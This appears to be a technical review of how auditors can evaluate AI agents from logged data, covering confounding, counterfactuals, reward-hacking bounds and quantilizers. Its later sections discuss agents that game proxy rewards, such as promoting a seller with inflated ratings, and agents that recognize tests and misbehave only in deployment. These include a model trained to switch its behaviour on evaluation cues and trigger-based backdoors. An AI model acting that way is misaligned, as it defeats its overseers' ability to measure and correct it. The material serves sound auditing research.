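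The data can show that a chosen L is too small, because the logged outcomes may already change faster than it allows. In another of the paper's experiments, on a biological classification dataset, samples of 10,000 records always contradicted L = 1 and usually L = 2. But the data never give an upper limit on L, because outcomes could change faster in the situations where the log lacks the action. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that choosing a value above the minimum is subjective, and they suggest starting from the decision instead. In the Yahoo example, one policy was sure to reach a click rate of 4.5 percent as long as L was at most 0.5, so an auditor would have to judge whether that limit is plausible.

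Assuming smoothness also makes the ends of the range harder to estimate. With five features per situation, as in the Yahoo data, halving the estimation error takes roughly 128 times as many records, compared with four times as many if the auditor assumes only that rewards are bounded. The method needs a meaningful measure of distance between situations. With very many features, most situations are far apart and the ranges become wide, which is likely to be a problem for requests written in free text.

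### Hidden influences on logged choices

An action can appear thousands of times in the log and still have an unknown effect because of confounding, which occurs when something missing from the log influenced both the choice of action and the outcome. For example, the earlier assistant may have read a buyer's past conversations while the log contains only the latest request. If the log contains everything the assistant used, there is no confounding, because its choices depend only on recorded information and independent randomness.

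Suppose half of all buyers do little laundry and half do a lot. Either washing machine satisfies 90 percent of the light users and 30 percent of the heavy users, so recommending either one to everybody would succeed 60 percent of the time. The earlier assistant knew about laundry habits from conversations that the log omits. It recommended the premium machine to two thirds of the light users and one third of the heavy users, and the basic machine to the rest. The log therefore shows a 70 percent success rate for the premium machine and 50 percent for the basic one. All three standard estimators would predict a 70 percent success rate for always recommending the premium machine, however long the log is.

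Suppose the auditor assumes no limit on hidden influences, and half the buyers received the premium recommendation, of whom 70 percent succeeded. The other half might all have failed or all have succeeded with that recommendation, so the success rate if every buyer had received it lies between 0.35 and 0.85. In *Causal Falsification of Digital Twins*, Cornish, Taufiq and colleagues (2023) extend this reasoning to sequences and prove that nobody can narrow the resulting bounds without further assumptions. The width of the range, as a share of its maximum, is 1 minus the probability that the logged actions match the whole sequence of interest. If each of five steps matches half the time, independently of the others, the range is 97 percent of its maximum width.

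A sensitivity model adds such an assumption by capping how strongly a hidden factor can shift the logged choices. Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2019), in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, use a cap called Γ. For any two actions a and a′, any recorded history h and any two values u and u′ of the hidden factor,

[μ(a|h,u) / μ(a′|h,u)] ÷ [μ(a|h,u′) / μ(a′|h,u′)] ≤ Γ

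where μ is the logging policy. Γ = 1 means that the hidden factor has no influence on the choices. In the laundry example, the odds of a premium recommendation were 2 to 1 for light users and 1 to 2 for heavy users, so the true value of Γ is 4.

For a single decision that ends in success or failure, the cap means that buyers who did not get the premium recommendation would have had odds of success with that machine within a factor of Γ of the odds for buyers who did. The table applies this to the laundry example, where the true value of either policy is 0.60.

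| Assumed cap Γ | Value of always recommending premium | Value of always recommending basic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.62 to 0.76 | 0.42 to 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.53 to 0.80 | 0.35 to 0.65 |
| No cap | 0.35 to 0.85 | 0.25 to 0.75 |

With Γ = 2, both ranges miss the true value because the cap is too low. An auditor cannot detect this from the log, so Namkoong and colleagues advise choosing Γ with help from experts who know how the original decisions were made. The auditor can also ask how strong the hidden influence would have to be to overturn a conclusion. The ranges for the two machines first overlap at a Γ of about 2.3, so the premium machine's apparent advantage is secure only if the assistant's hidden information had less influence than that.

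### Hidden influences over many decisions

Small hidden influences can add up to a large error when they affect every decision. Namkoong and colleagues show this with an example in which actions have no effect at all. A hidden coin flip determines whether a trajectory succeeds and also slightly shifts the logging policy's choices at every step. With Γ = 2, the policy chooses action 1 about 59 percent of the time in trajectories that will succeed and 41 percent in those that will fail. After one step, the estimated value of choosing action 1 is 0.59. After ten steps, trajectories that contain only action 1 are 32 times as likely to be successes as failures, so the estimated value of always choosing it is 0.97. The true value is 0.50 for any number of steps.

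They therefore developed narrower bounds for problems where a hidden factor affects only one decision and the auditor knows which one. They tested the bounds on a simulator of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that Oberst and Sontag built for *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*. Unrecorded illnesses influenced the first decision about antibiotics, while later treatment depended only on recorded measurements. Standard estimates exaggerated the benefit of giving antibiotics immediately. When the true Γ was 5, the new bounds correctly ranked immediate antibiotics above no initial antibiotics for any assumed Γ up to 5.6. A simpler bound, which multiplies or divides each outcome by Γ, supported the ranking only up to 1.75.

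The second simulation was about children with autism who spoke very little. One policy began with language therapy and added a speech-generating device for children who responded slowly, and the other used the device throughout. Clinicians' unrecorded impressions influenced the decision to add the device. When the therapy-first policy was actually worse, standard estimates ranked it higher, and the bounds for Γ = 2 showed that confounding could explain its entire apparent advantage. In a version where it was better, the bounds confirmed this up to Γ = 4.2. When the data contained no confounding, the new bounds could confirm the advantage up to Γ = 2.78, compared with 1.32 for the simpler bound.

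These results depend on the researchers knowing which decision the hidden factor affected. An assistant that consults unlogged conversations before every step would not meet this condition. Namkoong and colleagues note that even two to five confounded decisions would require a different method, because the optimization problem becomes much harder.

It also matters whether the hidden factor persists. *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* (Bruns-Smith, 2022) compares factors redrawn independently at every step, such as unexpected shocks to the oil supply, with lasting ones, such as a patient's undocumented chronic illness. If the factor is redrawn, past events don't help predict its next value, so the recorded situations remain Markov and an auditor can compute a worst case one step at a time. If it persists, past events do help predict it, so the recorded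 situations are no longer Markov.

Bruns-Smith compared a bound that assumes hidden factors are redrawn with a bound from Namkoong and colleagues that allows them to persist. Only the first decision was confounded. In a 20-step control task, the target policy was worth about −15.7 without confounding. The lower bound was −16.0 if the factor was redrawn and −64.5 if it might persist. The logging policy had earned about −18 in the main version of the task, so only the first bound was tight enough to show that the target policy was better. Persistence may not explain the whole gap, because Bruns-Smith's method also caps how strongly the hidden factor affects what happens next, and the two methods define Γ differently. When Bruns-Smith gave both methods the same Γ, the bounds that allow persistence improved in two of the four test environments but remained unusable in the other two.

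Kallus and Zhou (2020), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*, obtain the narrowest possible bounds for tasks that continue indefinitely by assuming "memoryless" confounding, which rules out hidden factors that past actions can change. Without this assumption, they warn, the bounds may have to be "exponentially conservative". A purchasing assistant could easily violate the assumption, because its early advice might change a buyer's unrecorded preferences, which then influence its later recommendations. Better logging can prevent confounding in future audits, but it can't recover information missing from existing logs.

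### What would have happened in one case

Suppose a randomized trial, which rules out confounding, has shown that machines A and B each succeed for exactly half of all buyers. One buyer bought A, and it failed. The chance that B would have succeeded for this buyer could be anything from 0 to 100 percent, because the trial measures how often each machine succeeds but not whether they succeed for the same people.

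| How the machines' outcomes are related | Both succeed | Only A succeeds | Only B succeeds | Both fail | Chance that B would have succeeded, given that A failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same buyers succeed with either machine | 50% | 0% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| The outcomes are unrelated | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| Each buyer succeeds with exactly one machine | 0% | 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% |

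All three rows give success rates of 50 percent, so no trial that gives each buyer one machine can distinguish them. Unequal success rates narrow the range. If A succeeds for 50 percent of buyers and B for 70 percent, then B must succeed where A fails for at least 20 percent of buyers. Since A fails for half of all buyers, the chance that B would have succeeded after A failed is between 40 and 100 percent.

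An analyst can get a single answer by using a structural causal model, a set of equations that compute each outcome from the situation, the action and random noise that stands for everything unrecorded. The analyst works out which noise values could have produced the observed outcome, changes the action, and recomputes the outcome with the same noise. But different equations can match every observable probability and still give different answers.

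Oberst and Sontag show this with an example that has four possible outcomes, given here as outcomes for washing machines.

| Outcome | Probability with A | Probability with B |
|---|---|---|
| Returned | 25% | 0% |
| Repaired | 25% | 25% |
| Kept but disliked | 30% | 25% |
| Kept and liked | 20% | 50% |

Suppose a buyer's machine A needed repair. A model can draw a random number between 0 and 1 and give each outcome a segment of that range as long as its probability. If the segments follow the order of the table, a repair with A means the number fell between 0.25 and 0.50. With B, the same numbers correspond to "kept but disliked". If the last two segments swap places, they correspond to "kept and liked". Both models fit the data perfectly, but each assigns probability 1 to a different outcome with B.

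Oberst and Sontag consider the first answer counterintuitive, because switching to B makes "kept but disliked" less likely and leaves the probability of a repair unchanged. They propose counterfactual stability to rule out such answers. Under this condition, a different outcome can replace the observed one only if the change of action multiplies its probability by a larger factor than the observed outcome's. With just two outcomes, the condition implies an older assumption called monotonicity, under which the action with the higher average success rate never fails where the other would have succeeded. If A and B both succeed half the time, monotonicity means that B would have failed wherever A failed. If A succeeds 50 percent of the time and B 70 percent, monotonicity gives a 40 percent probability that B would have succeeded where A failed, which is the lowest value possible with those rates.

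The Gumbel-max model satisfies counterfactual stability for any number of outcomes. It selects the outcome j with the largest value of

log P(j | x, a) + gⱼ

where P(j | x, a) is the probability of outcome j in situation x after action a, and each gⱼ is an independent random number from a Gumbel distribution. To answer a question about a single case, the analyst samples sets of these numbers that would have produced the observed outcome, then recomputes the winner with the other action's probabilities. For the repaired machine, the answer is a 77 percent chance that B would also have needed repair and a 23 percent chance that the buyer would have kept and liked it. As Oberst and Sontag acknowledge, no data could distinguish this model from others that match the same probabilities.

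"Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models" uses its causal model to find cases worth investigating. In its sepsis experiment, standard estimates wrongly favored the worse policy. The Gumbel-max estimate was just as optimistic, but the model also identified the tenth of simulated patients who had died but would supposedly have lived under the new policy. One such patient's record showed that the policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's blood sugar was dangerously low. The model wrongly predicted that this patient would have lived because its data did not include blood sugar, and checking that prediction led the researchers to the flaw.

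*Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) avoids relying on one model by computing bounds over many models that fit the data. Bounds that cover every compatible model are often very wide or run from 0 to 1, so the paper adds two assumptions to narrow them. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) derives bounds on the Gumbel-max answers when each probability is known only to within an interval. More data would shrink those intervals, but the choice of causal model would remain an assumption.

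### Refuting a simulator without being able to certify one

An auditor might use a simulator to predict what buyers would have done after different advice. Cornish and colleagues study how far records can test digital twins, which are simulators designed to predict how a real process would respond to different actions. They call a twin correct if it gives the right probabilities of future outcomes for every starting situation and sequence of actions.

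Even an infinite log cannot establish that a twin is correct without further assumptions, such as the absence of confounding. If some logged trajectories contain actions other than those being evaluated, the data do not show what the evaluated actions would have done in those cases. But the data can show that a twin is wrong. In the laundry example, the value of always recommending the premium machine lies between 0.35 and 0.85, whatever the hidden influences are. A twin that predicts 0.90 must therefore be wrong, but one that predicts 0.70 passes the test even though the true value is 0.60.

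Cornish and colleagues applied this test to the Pulse Physiology Engine, an open-source simulator of the human body, using hospital records of 11,677 sepsis patients. They tested 1,442 predictions about the first four hours of intensive care and corrected for the number of tests. They refuted at least one prediction for 10 of the 14 physiological quantities, including 24 of the 94 predictions about chloride in the blood, which Pulse consistently underestimated. They found many of these errors only because they compared patients whose condition had developed in similar ways, which gave narrower bounds. Without this step, they could refute just one of 46 chloride predictions.

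Comparing a simulator directly with the records can be misleading. In one comparison of bicarbonate levels, the simulator's average was close to that of patients who had received the same treatment, but the bounds showed that the simulator was wrong. In another, the averages were further apart, but the bounds did not rule out that the simulator was right. Patients who received a treatment may differ in unrecorded ways from those who did not, so a simulator can match the treated patients' average and still be wrong about patients as a whole.

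Randomized trials remove the confounding and can in principle confirm a simulator's predictions about groups, but not its predictions about single cases. If machine A succeeds in 50 percent of trials and machine B in 70 percent, B would succeed in at least 40 percent of the cases where A fails. The trials therefore refute a simulator that puts this figure at 20 percent, but they cannot rule out any figure from 40 to 100 percent. If both machines succeed exactly half the time, the trials cannot rule out any figure at all.

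## What the bounds imply for detecting high-reward misaligned policies

An auditor who suspects reward hacking usually sees only a proxy reward, and needs to know when a higher proxy reward guarantees a higher true reward. The answer depends partly on how far the trained policy has moved from the base policy, the trusted or earlier policy it is compared against.

### Why nearly every proxy is hackable

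Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy hackable if there are two policies that the proxy and the true reward rank in opposite orders. With J for a policy's average reward, this means that some π and π′ satisfy

J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

It can be proved that almost no proxy reward is unhackable if the agent can adopt any stochastic policy, meaning any assignment of probabilities to actions. Unless the true reward is the same for every policy, an unhackable proxy must either give every policy the same score, which makes it useless for training, or rank all policies exactly as the true reward does.

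Ratings can rank individual actions correctly and still rank policies incorrectly. Suppose washing machines A, B and C satisfy 20, 50 and 60 percent of buyers, and users rate the advice to buy them as helpful 20, 30 and 60 percent of the time. The ratings put the machines in the right order. An assistant that always recommends B gets 30 percent favorable ratings and satisfies 50 percent of buyers. One that recommends A and C half the time each gets 40 percent favorable ratings but satisfies only 40 percent of buyers. The second assistant gets better ratings because they understate how good B is relative to A and C.

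Skalse and colleagues show that the result still holds among near-optimal policies, so considering only policies that already score well on the proxy doesn't help. The result does not hold for a finite list of policies. The ratings in the example would be unhackable if the assistant had to pick one machine and always recommend it. But training adjusts a language model's probabilities by small amounts, so the model is not restricted to such a list.

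Hackability is therefore weak evidence against any particular agent. The definition counts every pair of policies, including pairs that training would never produce, and Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked. An auditor needs a result about the policy that training produced.

### How much true improvement a proxy gain guarantees

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, provide such a result. They describe a policy by its occupancy measure, the share of time it spends in each situation taking each action, with later steps discounted. They assume that the proxy and true rewards have a correlation of r > 0 across the situations and actions that the base policy visits. Their theorem is

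G ≥ (1/r) · ( g − √((1 − r²) · χ²) )

- G is the true gain, the new policy's average true reward minus the base policy's, in standard deviations of the true reward under the base policy.
- g is the proxy gain, measured the same way with the proxy reward.
- χ² is the chi-squared divergence between the two occupancy measures. It equals the variance of the weights w, where w is the new policy's occupancy of a situation and action divided by the base policy's.

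The proof splits the proxy into a part that follows the true reward and a remainder. After rescaling both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the base policy,

proxy = r · true + e

where the remainder e averages 0 under the base policy, is uncorrelated with the true reward, and has variance 1 − r². Averaging both sides over the new policy's behavior gives g = r · G + (average of e under the new policy). That last average equals the base policy's average of (w − 1) · e. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the root mean squares, which here are √χ² and √(1 − r²). Substituting this limit and solving for G gives the theorem.

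The remainder e is the part of the proxy that training can exploit. It cancels out over the base policy's behavior, but a new policy can choose actions where e is high more often. The further the new policy departs from the base policy, the more of its proxy gain could come from e.

Suppose r = 0.8 and the proxy gain is one standard deviation. The theorem then guarantees a true gain of at least 1.25 × (1 − 0.6 · √χ²), which is positive only while χ² is below about 2.8. A proxy gain of this size also requires a χ² of at least 1, because applying Cauchy–Schwarz to the whole proxy shows that the proxy gain g can't exceed √χ². The theorem therefore guarantees an increase in true reward only when χ² is between 1 and about 2.8.

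Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derive the exact worst case over all true rewards with correlation r:

smallest possible G = r · g − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − g²)

This guarantee is tighter, but it also reaches zero at χ² = g² / (1 − r²). The table compares the two guarantees for r = 0.8 and g = 1. It also gives the effective sample size for a single decision as a share of all records, 1 / (1 + χ²).

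| χ² | Effective share of records | True gain guaranteed by Laidlaw and colleagues | Exact worst case from Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 1.5 | 40% | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 33% | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| 2.78 | 26% | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 20% | −0.25 | −0.24 |
| 10 | 9% | −1.12 | −1.00 |

The following example shows how the bound separates a real improvement from a hack. An earlier assistant recommends machine A to 50 percent of buyers, machine B to 49 percent, and a suspect seller's machine to 1 percent. Machine A satisfies 40 percent of its buyers, machine B satisfies 60 percent, and the suspect seller's machine satisfies none. The ratings for A and B are accurate, but the seller has inflated its own machine's rating to 90 percent. Under the earlier assistant, the correlation between ratings and satisfaction is about 0.66.

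| | Always recommends B | Recommends B to 80% and the suspect machine to 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy gain | 0.90 | 1.46 |
| χ² | 1.04 | 4.31 |
| Largest χ² with a guaranteed improvement | 1.47 | 3.84 |
| Exact worst-case true gain | 0.25 | −0.13 |
| Actual true gain | 0.95 | −0.13 |

The assistant that promotes the suspect machine has the higher proxy reward, but it has moved too far from the earlier assistant for the bound to certify it. Its true reward is slightly lower than the earlier assistant's (0.480 compared with 0.494).

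### How departure affects both the estimate and the guarantee

For a single decision, χ² determines both the effective sample size and the guarantee, so moving away from the base policy shrinks the sample and weakens the guarantee. With 10,000 records and a χ² of 10, the auditor still has about 900 effective records and can estimate the proxy reward quite precisely. But more records do not strengthen the theorem's guarantee. With r = 0.8 and a proxy gain of 1, the true reward could still have fallen by a full standard deviation.

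In longer tasks, importance weighting of whole trajectories depends on the χ² divergence between the policies' distributions over trajectories, while the theorem uses the χ² divergence between their occupancy measures. The trajectory-level divergence is always at least as large, because an occupancy measure describes one step drawn at random from a trajectory, and discarding the other steps can't make the policies easier to distinguish.

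In the earlier 50-step example, where choices don't affect later situations, the trajectory-level χ² is about 116, but the occupancy-level χ² is only 0.1. With r = 0.8, a proxy gain above 0.19 standard deviations would guarantee a true improvement, even though whole-trajectory weighting could barely estimate that gain.

As with marginalized importance sampling, this advantage largely disappears if the situation has to include the agent's whole history. In the same example, with all steps weighted equally, the occupancy-level χ² then rises to about 25 and the required proxy gain to about 3 standard deviations. A coarser description of the situation is valid only if it determines both rewards. Laidlaw and colleagues prove one such case, in which the rewards depend on situations but not actions. For a purchasing assistant, the auditor would have to know which parts of a conversation matter to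 the true reward, which is part of what they are trying to find out.

### Why similar action probabilities are not enough

Developers usually limit a policy's departure by penalizing differences in its action probabilities, which are much easier to compute than occupancy measures. Over a long task, small differences in these probabilities can lead to very different outcomes. Suppose an assistant has a 0.1 percent chance at each step of accepting a seller's terms, after which it promotes that seller for the rest of the task. It will accept in about 10 percent of 100-step tasks. If training raises the chance to 1 percent per step, it will accept in 63 percent of them, although no action probability has changed by more than 0.9 percentage points.

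Laidlaw and colleagues prove that this problem is general. They consider any penalty that is an increasing function of an f-divergence between action probabilities, a family that includes chi-squared. For every such penalty and every r below 1, there is an environment in which some policy improves the penalized proxy score while its true reward falls below the base policy's. Their construction uses a rare, irreversible action like the one in the example. The new policy doubles the probability of that action, and the discount factor is close enough to 1 that the later consequences still count.

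The problem doesn't arise when the agent's only action is a complete response to a prompt, because the action-level and occupancy-level divergences are then equal. Laidlaw and colleagues prove a similar equivalence for text written token by token, provided the auditor sums the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergences over the tokens. KL divergence is the average logarithm of the importance weight under the new policy. The proof requires each sequence of actions to lead to exactly one situation, which no other sequence reaches. An assistant that searches live websites or talks to users doesn't meet that condition, because the same actions can produce different results.

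KL divergence also responds weakly to rare, extreme differences between policies. If a new policy spends 1 percent of its time on actions that the base policy takes once in a million, the KL divergence is only about 0.08, but χ² is about 100. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show that when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, some policies can earn arbitrarily high proxy reward under a KL penalty with no more true reward than the base model. Heavy-tailed means that extreme errors are more common than under, say, a normal distribution. The reward models they measured appeared to have light-tailed errors, for which they prove a much more favorable result, but they warn that future reward sources may differ.

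### What the guarantee requires

The auditor can compute the proxy gain without knowing the true reward, but not the correlation r. Because r compares the two rewards over the base policy's behavior, someone must have measured the true reward for a sample of that behavior. Laidlaw and colleagues show that a learned reward model has r ≥ 1 − ε if its mean squared error under the base policy is at most ε times the variance of the true reward. An error of 20 percent of the variance therefore gives an r of at least 0.8. This error must be measured against the true reward, because a reward model that predicts users' ratings almost perfectly could still have a low or negative correlation with how well their washing machines work.

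A small sample leaves r uncertain. If 50 measured outcomes show a correlation of 0.8, a standard approximation gives a 95 percent interval from about 0.67 to 0.88. For a proxy gain of one standard deviation, the largest χ² at which the theorem guarantees an improvement could be from 1.8 to 4.5.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no principled method for choosing r when it is unknown. An auditor in that position can turn the question around and calculate the correlation that a guarantee would need:

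r > √(1 − g² / χ²)

With g = 1 and χ² = 4, r must exceed 0.87. As with sensitivity analyses for hidden influences, the auditor learns how good the proxy would have to be and can ask people who know the task whether a proxy that good is plausible.

The divergence can also be hard to measure. Liu and colleagues estimate the occupancy weights by training a discriminator network to distinguish the two policies' behavior. They found that earlier work had trained this network too little, so its weights were inaccurate and the resulting policies still visited situations that the base policy rarely or never reached. Even with more training, the network detected no such situations in two of their simulated environments, and they could not tell whether there were none or the network had missed them. Underestimating χ² is dangerous because it can make a guarantee appear to hold when it doesn't.

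If the improvement is not certified, that is not evidence of hacking, because a policy can also depart from the base policy by getting better. Laidlaw and colleagues prove this for every r between 0 and 1 by constructing environments where real improvement is possible but their bound is never positive. One of these environments, with r = 0.5, has three kinds of interaction that are equally common under the base policy. Described as purchasing advice, they are:

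| Interaction | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Two machines are available and the assistant recommends the better one | 1 | 1 |
| Two machines are available and the assistant recommends the worse one | −1 | 0 |
| Only one machine is available | 0 | −1 |

A new assistant that always recommends the better of two machines gains 0.82 standard deviations of true reward and 0.41 of proxy reward. Its χ² is 0.67, but the bound can certify a proxy gain of this size only if χ² is at most 0.22. Moving the base policy only part of the way toward this assistant doesn't help, because the proxy gain and √χ² shrink in proportion. An auditor who treated every uncertified policy as a hack would reject this assistant, even though it is better than the base policy in every situation where it has a choice.

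A guarantee also covers only the average outcome. The new policy could be better for most buyers and disastrous for a few, so an auditor looking for a specific harmful strategy needs a different kind of bound.

### A cap on harm from limited departure

A quantilizer is an agent designed to limit such harm. It considers the actions that the base policy might take, keeps the fraction q with the highest proxy scores, and chooses among them in proportion to their base probabilities. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) gives a precise formula for this rule, which Taylor proposed in 2016. No action gets more than 1/q times its base probability. It follows that for any cost that is never negative,

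average cost under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) · average cost under the base policy

If 0.1 percent of the base policy's recommendations are harmful, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 makes harmful recommendations at most 1 percent of the time. This holds even if the proxy gives the harmful recommendations the highest scores, in which case an agent that maximized the proxy would make them every time. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares quantilizing to choosing at random from a large heap of apples with a single rotten one. The choice is very likely safe even if nobody has inspected any particular apple.

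The same cap holds for any policy whose importance weights never exceed 1/q, so an auditor can apply it to agents that are not quantilizers. Unlike the correlated-proxy theorem, it does not require the proxy to correlate with the true reward, but the auditor needs to know the largest weight and how often the base policy causes harm. A limit on χ² alone gives a looser cap. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 has a χ² of about 9, but other policies with the same χ² could raise the rate of harm from 0.1 percent to as much as 9.6 percent by increasing the probability of only the harmful actions.

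The cap weakens quickly over several decisions. If an agent applies the rule separately at three steps with q = 0.1, a harmful sequence can become 1,000 times as likely, so a base rate of 0.1 percent gives no protection. Applying the rule once to complete plans avoids this multiplication, but limits the agent to plans that the base policy might have produced. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) expects quantilizers to lose too much performance to be a worthwhile safeguard. That objection matters to a developer deciding how to build an agent, but not to an auditor applying the cap to an agent that already exists.

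### Four cases for an auditor

The conclusions an auditor can draw depend on whether the base policy's log covers the new policy's behavior and whether anyone has measured the true reward for that log.

| | True reward measured | True reward not measured |
|---|---|---|
| **New behavior covered** | An estimate of the true gain, which can confirm or rule out hacking | An estimate of the proxy gain, and the correlation that would guarantee an improvement |
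| **New behavior not covered** | A range for the true gain, often including both improvement and hacking | No conclusion about the true gain |

When the logged data cover the policy's actions and the auditor has measured outcomes, standard off-policy evaluation works with those outcomes in place of ratings, so the auditor doesn't need the correlated-proxy theorem. In the example with the suspect seller, the true reward fell by only 0.014. With 1,000 measured outcomes, a fitted model's standard error for this difference is about 0.013, so the fall could easily be due to chance. With 10,000, the standard error is about 0.004, and chance would be an unlikely explanation.

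Looking at each kind of action separately can reveal the hack with far fewer records. Among 1,000 records, about 10 would be recommendations of the suspect machine. Around 9 of those would have favorable ratings, but none of the buyers would be satisfied. This mismatch would be obvious even though its effect on the average would still be too small to distinguish from noise.

The log covers the new assistant's behavior well enough for the auditor to calculate a proxy gain of 1.46 standard deviations and a χ² of 4.31. With these values, an improvement is guaranteed only if the correlation between the proxy and the true reward is above 0.71. The actual correlation is 0.66, but the auditor can't learn this from the log or from more records of the same kind. The auditor can still rule out large increases in a specific kind of harm if they have separate evidence of how rarely the base policy causes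 it.

Suppose the earlier assistant recommended A and B equally often and never recommended the suspect machine. The ratings for A and B are accurate, so the measured correlation is 1. The new assistant recommends the suspect machine to 20 percent of buyers. The base policy never took that action, so the theorem no longer applies. Liu and colleagues make the same point about their worst case, in which the true reward of unvisited actions can be arbitrarily low. If rewards must lie between 0 and 1, the new assistant's true value is between 0.48 and 0.68, as in the earlier example of a seller missing from the log. The earlier assistant's true value was 0.50, so the new one could be much better or slightly worse.

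An auditor can often escape this case by running the new policy and having people judge the results. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) uses such judgments to correct a flawed proxy. People compare trajectories from the policy trained on the proxy with trajectories from a reference policy and choose the better one in each pair. When the proxy ranks a pair wrongly, the method mainly lowers the reward of the trajectory the proxy had overrated. The comparisons therefore focus on behavior that emerged in training and may be missing from the old log. They help an auditor only if the judges, unlike the original raters, can recognize a bad outcome.

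When a behavior is neither covered nor measured, an auditor can tell from the log that the new policy behaves differently, but a high proxy reward fits a real improvement and a hack equally well.

### Agents that recognize tests

Running the new policy in tests helps only if it behaves the same way in use. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, argues that a finite set of behavioral tests can't establish whether an agent is aligned if it can recognize them. The theorem has three assumptions:

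1. The evaluator observes behavior in only a finite set of interactions.
2. Agents can make their behavior depend on signals that accompany testing.
3. There are two possible agents, one aligned and one not, that behave identically in every tested interaction and differently elsewhere.

The probability of any test record is the product of the probabilities of the evaluator's inputs and the agent's responses. Both are the same for the two agents, so each record has the same probability under both agents, and no rule for interpreting the records can distinguish them.

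The conclusion follows almost entirely from the third assumption, which already states that the tests can't distinguish the two agents. The proof doesn't require the agent to recognize tests, since an agent that doesn't know it is being tested can also misbehave only on untested inputs. But if the agent can't recognize tests, an auditor can get representative results by drawing test inputs at random from real use. An agent that recognizes tests may behave differently when it gets the same request in real use, and adding more tests doesn't solve this if they share the features the agent uses to recognize them.

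Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, puts numbers on the problem. An agent behaves badly only when a trigger is present, which happens in a fraction ε of tests and a larger fraction δ of real use. The trigger changes the average loss by L. After m random tests, the worst-case average error of any estimate of the loss in real use is at least

(δ · L / 4) · (1 − ε)^m

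The factor (1 − ε)^m is the chance that no test contains the trigger. It plays the same role as the chance that a log contains no suspect recommendations in the bound on missing actions. If the trigger appears in 0.1 percent of tests and 20 percent of real use, and L = 1, the error after 1,000 tests is at least 0.018. With about 3,000 tests, there is a 95 percent chance that at least one contains the trigger. If the agent recognizes tests perfectly, ε is 0 and the minimum error stays at 0.05 however many tests the auditor runs.

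These figures assume that the auditor draws tests at random from a fixed distribution. If the auditor chooses each test based on earlier results, Srivastava's bound is much weaker, at (ε · L / 4) · (1 − m · ε), which is tiny for a rare trigger. To keep the trigger common in use but hidden from such an auditor, the paper assumes that real use supplies secret information, similar to a cryptographic key, that the auditor can't compute. A deliberately planted backdoor could work this way, but an agent that reacts to a prompt's style doesn't rely on a secret, so an auditor could look for the trigger by varying the style.

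Santos-Grueiro also proves a result that favors the auditor. If the signals carry only I nats of information about whether the agent is in a test, the probability of any behavior differs between tests and real use by at most √(2 · I). With I = 0.005, that is at most 10 percentage points. The difference would also be at most 10 points if no method could tell tests from real use with more than 55 percent accuracy. The auditor can train a classifier to look for features that distinguish the two, but the agent may find features that the classifier misses. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) makes a similar argument about leaked information and does not claim that anyone can measure or eliminate the leak in practice.

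One of the two demonstrations accompanying the theorem uses a simulated grid with lava. Every test layout had visible guardrails, but only half of the deployment layouts did. One agent always avoided the lava, while a second took a dangerous shortcut when it saw few guardrails. Over 100,000 test episodes each, the first agent failed 0.009 percent of the time and the second 0.008 percent. In deployment, the first failed 0.024 percent of the time and the second 48 percent. An auditor who removed the guardrails from some tests would have found the difference quickly.

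In the other demonstration, Santos-Grueiro trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, to output a "refuse" label when its instructions announced an evaluation and a "comply" label when they announced deployment. On new requests, it gave the intended label every time if the announcements kept their original wording. When they were reworded, it gave the intended label in only 15.9 percent of 2,880 cases, and it output "comply" once in the 1,440 deployment cases. The model had learned to react to particular phrases rather than to recognize tests in general.

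Santos-Grueiro presents the model as proof that such agents can exist, and argues that because about 1,500 ordinary training examples were enough, training's general tendency toward simple solutions can't be relied on to prevent them. But those examples explicitly taught the model to switch, so they aren't evidence of how often a model would learn to switch when its training only rewards good scores. Only studies of models trained that way can provide that evidence.

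Both authors recommend looking inside the model. Srivastava calculates how many samples an auditor would need with a probe, a detector that reads the model's internal activity and reports whether the trigger is active. If the probe's detection rate and its rate of correctly reporting no trigger add up to 1.8, about 62,000 samples are enough to estimate the loss in real use to within 0.05 with 95 percent confidence. The paper allows this auditor to draw samples from real use but doesn't allow auditors who see only behavior to do so, so part of the advantage comes from the samples rather than the probe. By a standard bound, an auditor who could score outcomes in real use directly would need only about 740 samples for the same accuracy, though for purchasing advice the scoring would be the hard part.

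Internal evidence has a similar logical limit. If two agents performed the same internal computations in every test and differed only afterwards, recordings of those computations could not distinguish the agents. Santos-Grueiro accepts that internal access may not solve the problem and that current tools may not be good enough. Internal access helps when the switch affects the model's computations during the test, for example if the model represents that it is being tested and uses this to choose its answer.

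Non-identifiability also doesn't prevent tests from exposing a bad agent, just as hospital records could refute a simulator but not certify one. Santos-Grueiro agrees that tests remain useful for finding failures, and that good behavior in a test is not a sign of deception.

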